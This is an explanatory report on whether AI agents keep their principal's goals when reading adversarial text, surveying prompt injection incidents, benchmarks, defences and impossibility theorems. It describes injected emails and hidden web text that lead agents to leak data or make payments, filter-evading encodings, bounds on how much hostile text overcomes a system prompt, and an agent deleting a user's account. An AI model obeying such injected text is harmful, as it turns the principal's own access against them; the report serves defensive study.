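# Can an AI agent keep its principal's goals when most of its context comes from adversaries?

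## Agents, principals and untrusted text

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the model carries it out by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a web page, run code or pay a bill. Most useful tasks also require the agent to read text that strangers wrote. A language model takes its instructions as text, so a stranger whose text the model reads can try to give it instructions too. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It raises the question of under what conditions an agent still pursues its user's task when people with other aims wrote much of what it read.

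### How an agent works

A language model takes a sequence of text and computes what should come next, one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). The text it is working from at any moment is its context. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so a conventional program around it does that, and the two take turns.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks this exchange into six steps. The program first puts the system prompt, which holds the builder's standing instructions, and the user's request into the context. It may then fetch documents from a database and add them. The model may write out some reasoning. It then writes a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The program runs the call and appends the result to the context, and the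 model continues from the longer text. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a tool call.

Ordinary programs take different kinds of input through separate interfaces. An agent keeps everything in one stream, with markers called role tags separating the kinds of text. There are usually four tags. "System" marks the builder's instructions, "user" the request, "assistant" the model's own earlier output, and "tool" the results of calls. The model computes each token from the whole stream, so text under the tool tag can change the next action just as text under the user tag can. An agent needs this to be useful. For example, an assistant choosing a hotel has to take into account the prices it reads. Builders train models to rank the tags, in what they call an instruction hierarchy, but this ranking is a learned tendency that the surrounding program does not enforce.

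Suppose that a user, Ines, types this to her email assistant:

> Read this week's emails about the Lisbon conference, check the hotels they link to, and send Maria a summary with the cheapest room near the venue.

The assistant searches the inbox and finds several dozen messages, many with long threads quoted underneath. It opens the hotel pages, which contain reviews, advertisements and booking terms. By the time it writes to Maria, it has read 100,000 words of this material. Ines's request is 30 words, or 0.03 per cent of the text. If the builder's system prompt is 2,000 words, the builder and Ines together wrote about 2 per cent of it.

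Honest people probably wrote nearly all of the rest, but the role tags do not distinguish their text from anyone else's. A tag records how text arrived but not who wrote it, so a note Ines sent to herself and a message from a stranger have the same tool tag.

### Principals and outsiders

The principal, here Ines, is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. Untrusted text is any part of the context that someone other than the principal or the system's builder could have written or altered, so even an honest colleague's email is untrusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) includes web pages, files, email, tool results, the output of other agents and any memory that the agent keeps between sessions. It treats the user's own typing as trusted but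 acknowledges that this can be wrong, because people paste things. If Ines copies a paragraph from a website into her request, a stranger's words appear under the user tag.

Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in an agent's context to make it depart from what its principal wants. In a direct injection, the outsider types the text into the user's turn, as when a customer tries to talk a shop's service agent out of the shop's refund rules. In an indirect injection, the outsider leaves the text somewhere the agent will later read it. This is the main danger for an agent that reads mail and the web. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would type the prompt directly. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on Microsoft's Bing Chat that an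 attacker with no access to a system could steer it by writing on a page it was likely to retrieve.

Early injections were blunt commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how they came to resemble the confidence tricks that people play on office workers. Its main example is an email that outside researchers tried on ChatGPT in 2025. The email looked like ordinary correspondence about a company restructuring and presented the transfer of an employee's details as another routine task. The attack worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research into the day's emails about a new employee process. That innocent and quite specific request resembles the one Ines made.

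### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The engineers also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The customer presumably had no permission to write there, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote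 the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write into its own directory, but some people had legitimate reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more. Hardy thinks the underlying fault is that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" but cannot specify which authority it is using at a given moment. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

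An email assistant is a deputy in the same sense, a program with legitimate powers that an outsider can steer. It holds Ines's right to read her whole mailbox and send mail in her name, and someone with neither right can write the text that leads it to use them. Hardy's problem with simple prohibitions also applies here. A rule against acting on anything in an email would stop the assistant from doing its task, since Ines told it to open links in the emails. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, meaning that the principal authorises the agent to choose its next step based on what it finds. They criticise many defences for working only because they suppress that dependence.

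The comparison holds less well for the fix. Hardy's compiler did exactly what its code specified, and an engineer could find where the customer's file name entered. Narisetty and colleagues make a similar point with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers stopped it with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the visitor's input, so the database can only read that input as data. This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data, which English lacks. "Please forward this to accounts" can be an instruction in one email and a quotation in another, and the model has to work out which it is.

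### Incidents

Such attacks reach products in daily use. Cline, an AI tool for programmers, used an agent to sort the bug reports, or issues, that anyone could file on its public GitHub repository. On 9 February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that text in an issue could take control of this agent, and that further weaknesses then gave access to the credentials Cline uses to publish its software. Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown person used the flaw to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated it also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the machine. The security blog grith.ai, in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), counted about 4,000 downloads and traced the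 stolen credential back to the title of a single issue. The injected text was the first step, but the attacker also needed a flaw in how GitHub's build system stores temporary files and loose handling of credentials at Cline.

A second case, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is closer to Ines's assistant because it answers questions from a company's mail, chats and files. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three attacks, found by the security firm Cato Networks, in which an email makes Copilot leak private data. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). When the victim later asked Copilot for something legitimate, Copilot retrieved the email with the other mail, and data went to the attacker's server. Microsoft blocked the three attacks between 17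 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no use of them outside its own research.

Criminals have begun to try prompt injection. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported no "significant adoption of this technique by attackers". By July 2026, the security firm Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another firm, Barracuda, had found phishing emails that try to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Neither finding establishes how often these attempts succeed.

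### What the attacker can do

Any claim that an agent is safe depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. The rest of this report assumes a strong attacker who can write any amount of untrusted text and knows how the agent and its defences work. The attacker cannot change the principal's request, the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour) or the surrounding program. Narisetty and colleagues describe nearly the same threat model as standard in the field. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) sets the same limits on what the attacker can control when agents browse the web, though it allows the attacker only ten rounds of trial and error.

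Some real attacks fall outside this boundary. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that any extension in a user's browser could forge the click that starts a built-in task in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browsing agent, and so make the agent read the user's mail. Because the attacker fakes the request itself, an agent that served the request faithfully would still do the damage. The program surrounding the agent can also be weaker than its builder believes. AIAIAI.FYI notes that in the Copilot case, a documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

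An attacker who knows the defence can mount an adaptive attack, revising it repeatedly against that particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to extract forbidden content. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks got through most of these defences. The adaptive attacks, run with no tight limit on computing power, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. A low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is safe.

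Those scores are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. They mean little unless we know how many tries count as one attempt. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced, against adaptive injections in programming tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one try, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every try had independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in 38 per cent of cases with ten tries and 99 per cent with a hundred. So repeated tries were much less effective in some cases than in others, but an attacker who can send a hundred emails should still expect to succeed more often than not.

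### AgentDojo

Many of the numbers in this field come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings (an office workspace with mail and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and gives the agent 74 tools. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 test cases. In each, the attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the bill got paid and whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an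 injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They report three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate. The first two matter because an agent that refused every task would have the best possible attack success rate, zero. The environment has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs.

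Debenedetti and colleagues meant others to add new attacks to AgentDojo, but many later papers use only its built-in attacks. Scores obtained this way have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed. AgentDojo's contexts are also much shorter than that of Ines's assistant. In the original version, the longest tasks give the model about 7,000 tokens of data, while the assistant's 100,000 words of mail and web pages are roughly 130,000 tokens.

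## Preserving a goal compared with filtering out attacks

A filter labels or rewrites incoming text before the agent acts on it. Many defences against prompt injection are filters, often small classifiers that read each tool result and remove whatever looks like an attack. Goal preservation is a property of the agent's behaviour, meaning that the agent keeps acting for its principal's aims whatever the untrusted text contains. Researchers have tried to define this precisely in several ways. One definition requires the agent to obey no instruction from an outsider. Another, invariance, requires it to behave the same with and without the hostile passage. A third requires every action to serve the task the principal stated.

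Four cases from Ines's week show where these standards differ.

- Maria emails a list of things to do before the conference, and Ines asks the assistant to carry it out. It should do so.
- Ines asks the assistant to buy a good suitcase. A seller has posted a false review praising its own product. The review contains no instruction. The assistant should buy the suitcase it would have bought without the review.
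- While summarising hotels, the assistant reads an email from a stranger who has found that the conference's payment page is a forgery and asks the reader to have Ines stop her payment. The stranger is right, and the assistant should tell Ines.
- A hotel page contains invisible text that tells AI assistants to send the user's invoices to an outside address. The assistant should ignore it.

| Standard | To-do list | False review | True warning | Hidden command |
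|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Wrong: it looks like an attack | Wrong: it looks like any other review | Wrong: it looks like phishing | Right, unless well disguised |
| Obey no outsider | Wrong: forbids the task | Wrong: permits the bad purchase | Wrong: forbids passing it on | Right |
| Invariance | Right | Right | Depends on whether someone has classed it as hostile | Right |
| Serve the stated task | Right, but also admits items an attacker adds | Wrong: permits the bad purchase | Wrong: it is not part of the task | Right |

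### What a filter can see

A filter classifies text, but whether an action is legitimate depends on who asked for it. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a similar test for web agents, and for each one could describe an ordinary situation in which a user would ask for the same action. One injected instruction is to move $30,000 in transfers of under $10,000 each. Someone paying a deposit on a house under a daily transfer limit might ask for the same thing, even though it looks criminal.

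This shows that the action alone does not identify an attack. A filter on tool results can also use the fact that Ines did not type the text, but that identifies an attack only if tool results never contain instructions worth following. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases, includes helpful third-party instructions in every task. Filters such as ProtectAI and PIGuard could not distinguish these from attacks, and the agent's task completion rate fell to almost zero.

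Other attacks get past a filter because they look ordinary. OpenAI argues that spotting a fully developed attack amounts to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. The restructuring email in its example said that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles. The recipient's employer would know whether that was true, but a classifier that sees only the email cannot tell. This is an argument about what information classifiers have, and OpenAI gives no error rates for them. The agent has to judge the same claims, but it can also use the user's request and the rest of the mailbox.

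OpenAI concludes that builders should limit what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker whose employer expects some customers to lie, and so uses the computer system to cap refunds. One such limit in ChatGPT, called Safe Url, detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

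### Obeying no outsider

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, a defence that treats every instruction from an untrusted part of the context as malicious. IntentGuard makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow, then searches the context for the passage each one came from. If the passage is untrusted, IntentGuard either alerts the user or masks the passage and reruns the model. In one test on web tasks, it cut the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100 to 8.5 per cent.

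Kang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks, such as completing a to-do list from an email, require the agent to follow instructions it finds. They argue that the only secure way to allow this is for the user to mark the relevant text as trusted. This would work for Maria's list, but Ines would have to mark only the list, because marking the whole email would mean also trusting whatever strangers had written in the thread quoted below it.

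Much ordinary text contains instructions. In an earlier paper, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), Siu, He and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website. The user wants the agent to obey "bake at 350°F", even though a stranger wrote it. They therefore count an outsider's instruction as an injection only if the resulting action fails to serve the user's objective.

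Siu and colleagues' harder example is a recipe page that tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They call obeying it a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying serves the objective of buying ingredients. Their formula, however, permits the payment. It requires every action to serve the objective, and every instruction either to come from an authenticated source or to lead to an action that serves the objective. The payment meets both requirements no matter who chose the card. To rule it out, they would need a further rule that reserves some choices for the principal, even when an outsider's choice would get the task done.

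A ban on obeying outsiders also does not stop an assistant from believing a false review and buying the wrong suitcase, because the assistant has not obeyed anyone by doing so.

### Invariance

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, which trains models towards invariance, write the goal as

B_θ(c̃) ≡ B_θ₀(c)

Here c is the clean context, and c̃ is the same context with the attacker's passage inserted into a tool result. The original model is θ₀ and the defended model is θ. B is the distribution over everything the agent goes on to do. ≡ means that both sides give the same joint probabilities for whether the user's task succeeds and whether the attacker's goal comes about.

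This handles the false review correctly because it concerns a passage's effect rather than its form. The assistant fails if the review changes which suitcase it buys. Maria's list is also handled correctly, since it appears in both contexts.

Invariance is a good way to score an experiment, but it does not give a working agent a rule to follow. Someone has to decide which passage to take out. The researcher who inserted the passage knows which one it is, but nobody knows this for Ines's inbox, and the assistant sees only one of the two contexts. If the stranger's warning counts as hostile, the assistant has to behave as though it never arrived, and Ines loses her money. Requiring invariance to all untrusted text would avoid the decision, but then hotel prices could not affect the choice of hotel. The comparison with the original model also counts a bad purchase as a success if the original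 model would have made it anyway.

### Serving the stated task

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an instruction serves the user's task rather than whether it is harmful. An instruction e passes if ContributesTo(e, t) is true for at least one of the user's tasks t, meaning that e helps to achieve t given the conversation so far. A conversation has "task alignment" if all the assistant's plans and tool calls pass.

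The Task Shield defence uses a language model to check whether instructions serve the user's tasks. The model extracts every instruction from each message, including implied ones, and scores from 0 to 1 how much it contributes to each task. If every score is zero, Task Shield flags the instruction and reminds the agent what the user asked for. It also blocks any tool call that fails this check.

Jia and colleagues tested the Task Shield defence on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The most effective of three fixed attacks succeeded in 47.7 per cent of cases without a defence and 2.1 per cent with Task Shield. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task in 69.8 per cent of cases with Task Shield, up from 50.1 per cent without a defence. A conventional injection detector cut the attack success rate to 8.0 per cent, but the agent using it completed only 41.2 per cent of tasks when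 there was no attack, compared with 69.1 per cent without a defence and 73.2 per cent with Task Shield.

Part of Task Shield is itself a filter, since it labels tool results before the agent acts on them. In AgentDojo's Slack setting with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, this part alone reduced the attack success rate from 57.1 to 4.8 per cent. Checking only the agent's tool calls reduced it to 7.6 per cent, and doing both reduced it to 1.0 per cent. So a filter can do much better when it knows what the user asked for. However, none of these attacks adapted to the defence. An attack needs only a score above zero to pass the check, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the checking model may fail if an attacker probes it.

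In one of their examples, a user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", a tool returns two chores, and the vague request becomes two specific ones. But an item that an attacker adds to the list becomes part of the request in the same way. *AutoDojo* (2026) measured this risk by attacking agents on AgentDyn's tasks. When the user had fully specified the task, the attack success rate never exceeded 25.4 per cent in the GitHub setting or 15.3 per cent in the shopping setting, whatever the defence. When the user had left the actions open, it reached 77.8 per cent in both. A third setting, daily life, showed no such pattern, perhaps because the agent made similar tool calls for every type of task.

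The test also fails on the false review, because buying a suitcase is what Ines asked for. It fails on the warning because stopping a payment contributes nothing to a summary of hotels. Task Shield would therefore flag the email Ines most needs to hear about.

### The defense trilemma

A filter may be unable to give the right verdict for every input, even when everyone agrees on what that verdict is. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for one kind of filter, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

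Let X be the set of possible prompts. A function f scores how badly the model behaves in response to each prompt, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper is a function D that turns a prompt x into another prompt D(x). Apart from a technical condition on X, the theorem has four premises:

1. X is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece.
2. The score f is continuous, and both safe and unsafe prompts exist.
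3. The wrapper D is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
4. D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

D therefore cannot make every prompt safe. Suppose that the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, that each number is its own score, and that τ is 0.5. D has to leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, and because D is continuous, it also has to leave their limit, 0.5, unchanged. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so D lets through a prompt that is not safe. The general proof works the same way, with connectedness guaranteeing that some unsafe prompt is a limit of safe ones.

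This prompt lies exactly on the threshold, which may be harmless if the threshold is strict. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues also assume that the score rises past the threshold faster than the wrapper can bring it down. They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, dividing prompts into cells by how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did. But the researchers had designed the wrapper for the test, and it moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have made them safer. The result is therefore weak evidence about defences in use.

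The theorem does not apply to a wrapper that may refuse inputs. In the example with numbers, let D leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and turn everything else into 0. Every prompt that D outputs is then safe, and D has not changed any that were already safe. But D's output jumps at 0.5, and a refusal is a jump of this kind. Bhatt and colleagues list blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters and safety training as outside their result. A filter that refuses prompts still has to determine which side of the threshold a prompt is on, and the theorem does not address how hard that is.

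Continuity is also a doubtful assumption for text. Prompts are strings of tokens, and there is nothing halfway between "pay" and "do not pay". If each string is a separate point, X is not connected and the proof fails. Bhatt and colleagues reply, correctly, that one can always fit a continuous surface through a finite set of observed prompts. But the prompt that gets through may then lie between actual strings, in which case no attacker can send it.

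They also prove a version for finite sets that doesn't require continuity. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone and makes every prompt safe must turn two different prompts into the same one. If it rewrites an attack u as a safe prompt s, it also leaves s unchanged, so both come out as s. This is hardly a flaw, since the wrapper is meant to replace attacks with harmless text. The only practical consequence is that the model can no longer tell that an attack took place, so the builder has to log attacks before the wrapper runs.

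### When the filter is faster than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that screen for dangerous prompts and run much faster than the model they protect, as a filter usually must to be worth adding. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist an attacker and a model such that no filter of this kind can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, even though the model finds and follows the harmful instructions hidden in them.

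The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard puzzle is to compute r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut, but everyone else has to square repeatedly, t times, starting from r. In the proof, the attacker encrypts an instruction with the solution as the key. The result looks random, so the attacker uses it to make the random choices involved in generating an innocent prompt, and the prompt looks like any other to the filter. The model has time to do the t squarings and recover the instruction, but the filter does not.

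Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, since it looks for puzzles in its prompts. They showed that fast filters cannot protect every possible model, which leaves open whether they can protect a particular one. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by reporting that the results should hold for any filter-based system. It also describes a related attack that worked in practice, in which researchers encoded forbidden requests so that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could read and answer them but their filters could not read them.

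Letting the filter rewrite prompts does not solve the problem. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, can survive a certain class of edits, then hidden instructions can survive a filter that makes those edits. Their main theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model, but someone would then have to align that filter. They conclude that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement.

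They are concerned with people who ask a chatbot for harmful information. An agent mostly does harm through its actions, and some actions are easy to check. For example, a rule that the assistant may email only Maria works no matter how well a web page hides its instructions. This is consistent with their theorem on output filters, which covers outputs whose harm is hard to determine. They note that a filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to determine.

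### Judgement or a hard boundary

The success of such simple rules is the basis of an objection to treating prompt injection as a problem of alignment, that is, of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Critics say this approach encourages builders to rely on the model's judgement where they need a hard boundary. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that safety in action "cannot be installed in weights". In Li and Zhao's view, an action is safe only if the user granted the authority it uses and no injected instruction controls it. They say that the text the model reads contains neither what authority the user granted nor the true source of an instruction, so training can teach a model only to react to suspicious wording.

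Li and Zhao cite a model that was trained to reject injections but still deleted a user's account in 78 per cent of attacks that avoided the usual wording of injections, for example by presenting the deletion as part of a product test. The same model without the training refused. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step on 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the untrained model. Li and Zhao would instead have a program outside the model compare each action with what the user authorised, then allow it, narrow it or refer it to a person.

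This evidence counts heavily against the defences in question, but it does not show that all training would fail. The context contains some of the missing information. Ines asked for one summary to be sent to Maria, and the role tags separate her request from the hotel pages. Dhouib and colleagues report a trained model that resisted nearly all fixed injections while losing one percentage point in ordinary performance. The case for a boundary holds even if training helps, because a trained model will sometimes be fooled and an attacker can keep trying, whereas no wording can make a conventional program email a forbidden address.

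Siu and colleagues reply that restricting an agent's powers does not ensure it uses them appropriately for the task. They regard training and outside checks as complementary. Someone also has to set the restrictions, and Li and Zhao list how to do this for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. When Ines asks the assistant to carry out Maria's list, she authorises actions she may not have read. *AgentDyn* found that Progent, a defence that enforces tool permissions, made agents much less useful because accurate permissions were hard to set across many tools.

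Even a well-chosen boundary doesn't stop every attack. It can ensure that the assistant writes only to Maria and spends no more than Ines allows, but a false review could still lead the assistant to buy a bad suitcase within that budget. The purchase would break no rule, so it counts as a failure only when judged against what Ines wanted.

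## Whether a large amount of hostile text outweighs a short instruction

Ines's request is one sentence in a context of about 100,000 words, nearly all written by strangers. If enough of those strangers were hostile, their text might outweigh the request. A 2023 theorem appears to prove that it would, but the proof depends on an assumption about how the model treats text from different sources. Experiments have found that the amount of hostile text often matters less than its wording, how the attacker spreads it over time, and what the agent has already done.

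### A model as a mixture of two writers

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two imaginary writers, one well behaved and one ill behaved. Before the model reads anything, the ill-behaved writer has a small weight, α, and the well-behaved writer has the rest:

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

P(s) is the probability that the model assigns to a text s, while P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities under the ill-behaved and well-behaved writers. As the model reads, the weights on the two writers shift towards whichever was more likely to produce the text so far. Once the ill-behaved writer has most of the weight, the model continues the text as that writer would.

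One can split any model this way on paper, for example by sorting the sources of its training data into good and bad. The theorems also need the two writers to differ in a steady way, which Wolf and colleagues describe with three more quantities (all logarithms here are natural):

- β is the least evidence that a sentence by the ill-behaved writer gives, on average, about who wrote it. After any number of such sentences, the average of ln(P₋/P₊) for the next one is greater than β.
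- β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence in the other direction, when the well-behaved writer is writing.
- σ measures how much the evidence varies. Over n sentences, the variance of the total is less than nσ².

They also rate every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as agreeableness. The ill-behaved writer's average rating must never rise above some negative number γ, whatever text came before.

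The proof adds up evidence, as a detective would. After the model has read a text s, the odds of the ill-behaved writer against the well-behaved one are given by

ln(odds) = ln(α/(1 − α)) + ln(P₋(s)/P₊(s))

Suppose that ln(1/α) is 30, so the ill-behaved writer starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion, and that β is 20. The log odds in favour of the ill-behaved writer start at −30. One typical sentence from that writer raises them to −10, and a second raises them to +10, which is odds of about 22,000 to 1.

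Theorem 1 makes this exact. For any small number ε, there is a text of

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences after which the average rating of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. To prove it, Wolf and colleagues note that if texts by the ill-behaved writer give more than β of evidence per sentence on average, at least one text must give that much. They then show that the model's average rating differs from the ill-behaved writer's by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s). A text that makes the last ratio smaller than αε/4 brings this difference below ε, and the theorem's formula is the number of sentences needed to do so. With the values above and ε = 0.1, it comes to 1.7, so two sentences are enough.

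Making bad behaviour rarer helps little, because α appears only inside a logarithm. If training made the ill-behaved writer a thousand times less likely, the attacker would need about a third of a sentence more text.

### What a protective prompt adds

Theorem 2 covers a model with a protective text, such as a system prompt, at the start of its context. Let s₀ be this text, made up of |s₀| sentences sampled from the well-behaved writer. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a hostile text that overcomes it, with a length in sentences of

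(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/δ + ln 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

The first term is the bound from Theorem 1, with δ also replacing ε. The second accounts for the protective text, since each protective sentence adds at most β′ of evidence on average and each hostile sentence removes at least β. The third allows for protective text that happens to be unusually strong evidence. The final 1 is an opening hostile sentence, needed because the theorem assumes the writers differ clearly only after something bad has appeared.

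For a protective prompt of ten sentences, take ln(1/α) = 30, β = 20, β′/β = 1.5, σ/β = 0.35 and δ = 0.1. The bound is

(30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/20 + 1.5 × 10 + 0.35 × √(10/0.1) + 1 = 1.7 + 15 + 3.5 + 1 ≈ 21

Ten protective sentences therefore raise the number of sentences an attacker needs from about 2 to about 21, and twenty would raise it to about 38. The builder can always lengthen the required attack by adding protective sentences, but this never stops an attacker who can write any amount of text.

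The formula depends on the number of protective and hostile sentences but not on the hostile share of the context, because text that either writer was equally likely to produce, such as an honest hotel description, doesn't change the odds. If the 2,000-word system prompt of Ines's assistant has 100 sentences, the bound is about 164 hostile sentences. At 20 words each, that is roughly 3 per cent of what the assistant reads. So if the theory described the assistant correctly, hostile text would outweigh the system prompt long before it made up most of the context. The bound is an upper limit, so a shorter text might be enough.

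These values are dated, since they come from Llama 2, a 2023 model family. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two writers from a real model, so they used stand-ins. The well-behaved writer was the 13-billion-parameter chat model, and the ill-behaved one was a copy they had trained to be disagreeable. Their ranges across behaviours go up to β = 5, β′/β = 3 and σ/β = 1, which would put the ten-sentence example at about 48 hostile sentences. They also fed the chat model text from its disagreeable copy. It turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

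### What the theorems assume

If training removed the ill-behaved writer, α would be zero and no text could bring it back. Wolf and colleagues claim only that training fails when it makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it. It is hard to rule out by testing that some bad behaviour remains, because a weight of one in ten trillion would never show up in ordinary use. Besides a positive α, the theorems require that the ill-behaved writer stay ill behaved no matter what it reads, and that every further sentence provide evidence at the same rate. If later sentences provide less evidence, more text is needed.

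The theorems also prove that a suitable text exists, but not that an attacker can find it. The proof samples text from the ill-behaved writer, to which nobody has direct access. Wolf and colleagues respond that a trained copy worked as a substitute in their experiments. They also prove that most texts by the ill-behaved writer will work if they are long enough. With the values above and no protective prompt, five sentences would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. Finding a suitable text is therefore not very difficult for an attacker who can download and retrain the model, but it may be harder for one who can only send text to a closed model and observe the results.

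For an agent, the most doubtful assumption is that everything in the context is evidence about who is writing. This makes sense for a model that continues a single document, since a story with a cruel first page will probably have a cruel second page. But the emails in an inbox are weak evidence about the character of the assistant reading them, because a loyal assistant receives just as many hostile emails as a disloyal one. If a model has learned to treat text under the tool tag this way, a hostile email is equally probable under both writers, so ln(P₋/P₊) is zero. Then β is zero for such text, the premise of the theorems fails, and even a thousand hostile emails don't shift the odds.

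Partly discounting strangers' text would not be enough. The 100,000 words that Ines's assistant reads amount to about 5,000 sentences. If all of them were hostile and there was no protective prompt, they could overcome a starting margin of 30 with an average of 0.006 of evidence each, compared with the 20 that Wolf and colleagues measured. On this theory, whether a large amount of hostile text outweighs a short instruction depends on how completely the model separates what it reads from what it should do. The theory does not predict how well a given model does that.

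### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Wolf and colleagues tested traits such as agreeableness. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether an agent keeps a goal over a long context. They put agents in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no share served both goals. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and could buy and sell shares. The agent then received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but never directly told it to switch.

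They measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline that had no pressure:

GD = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in companies that fit its goal, in the baseline (b) and under pressure (e). If it invested 80 per cent in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure, the drift score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero.

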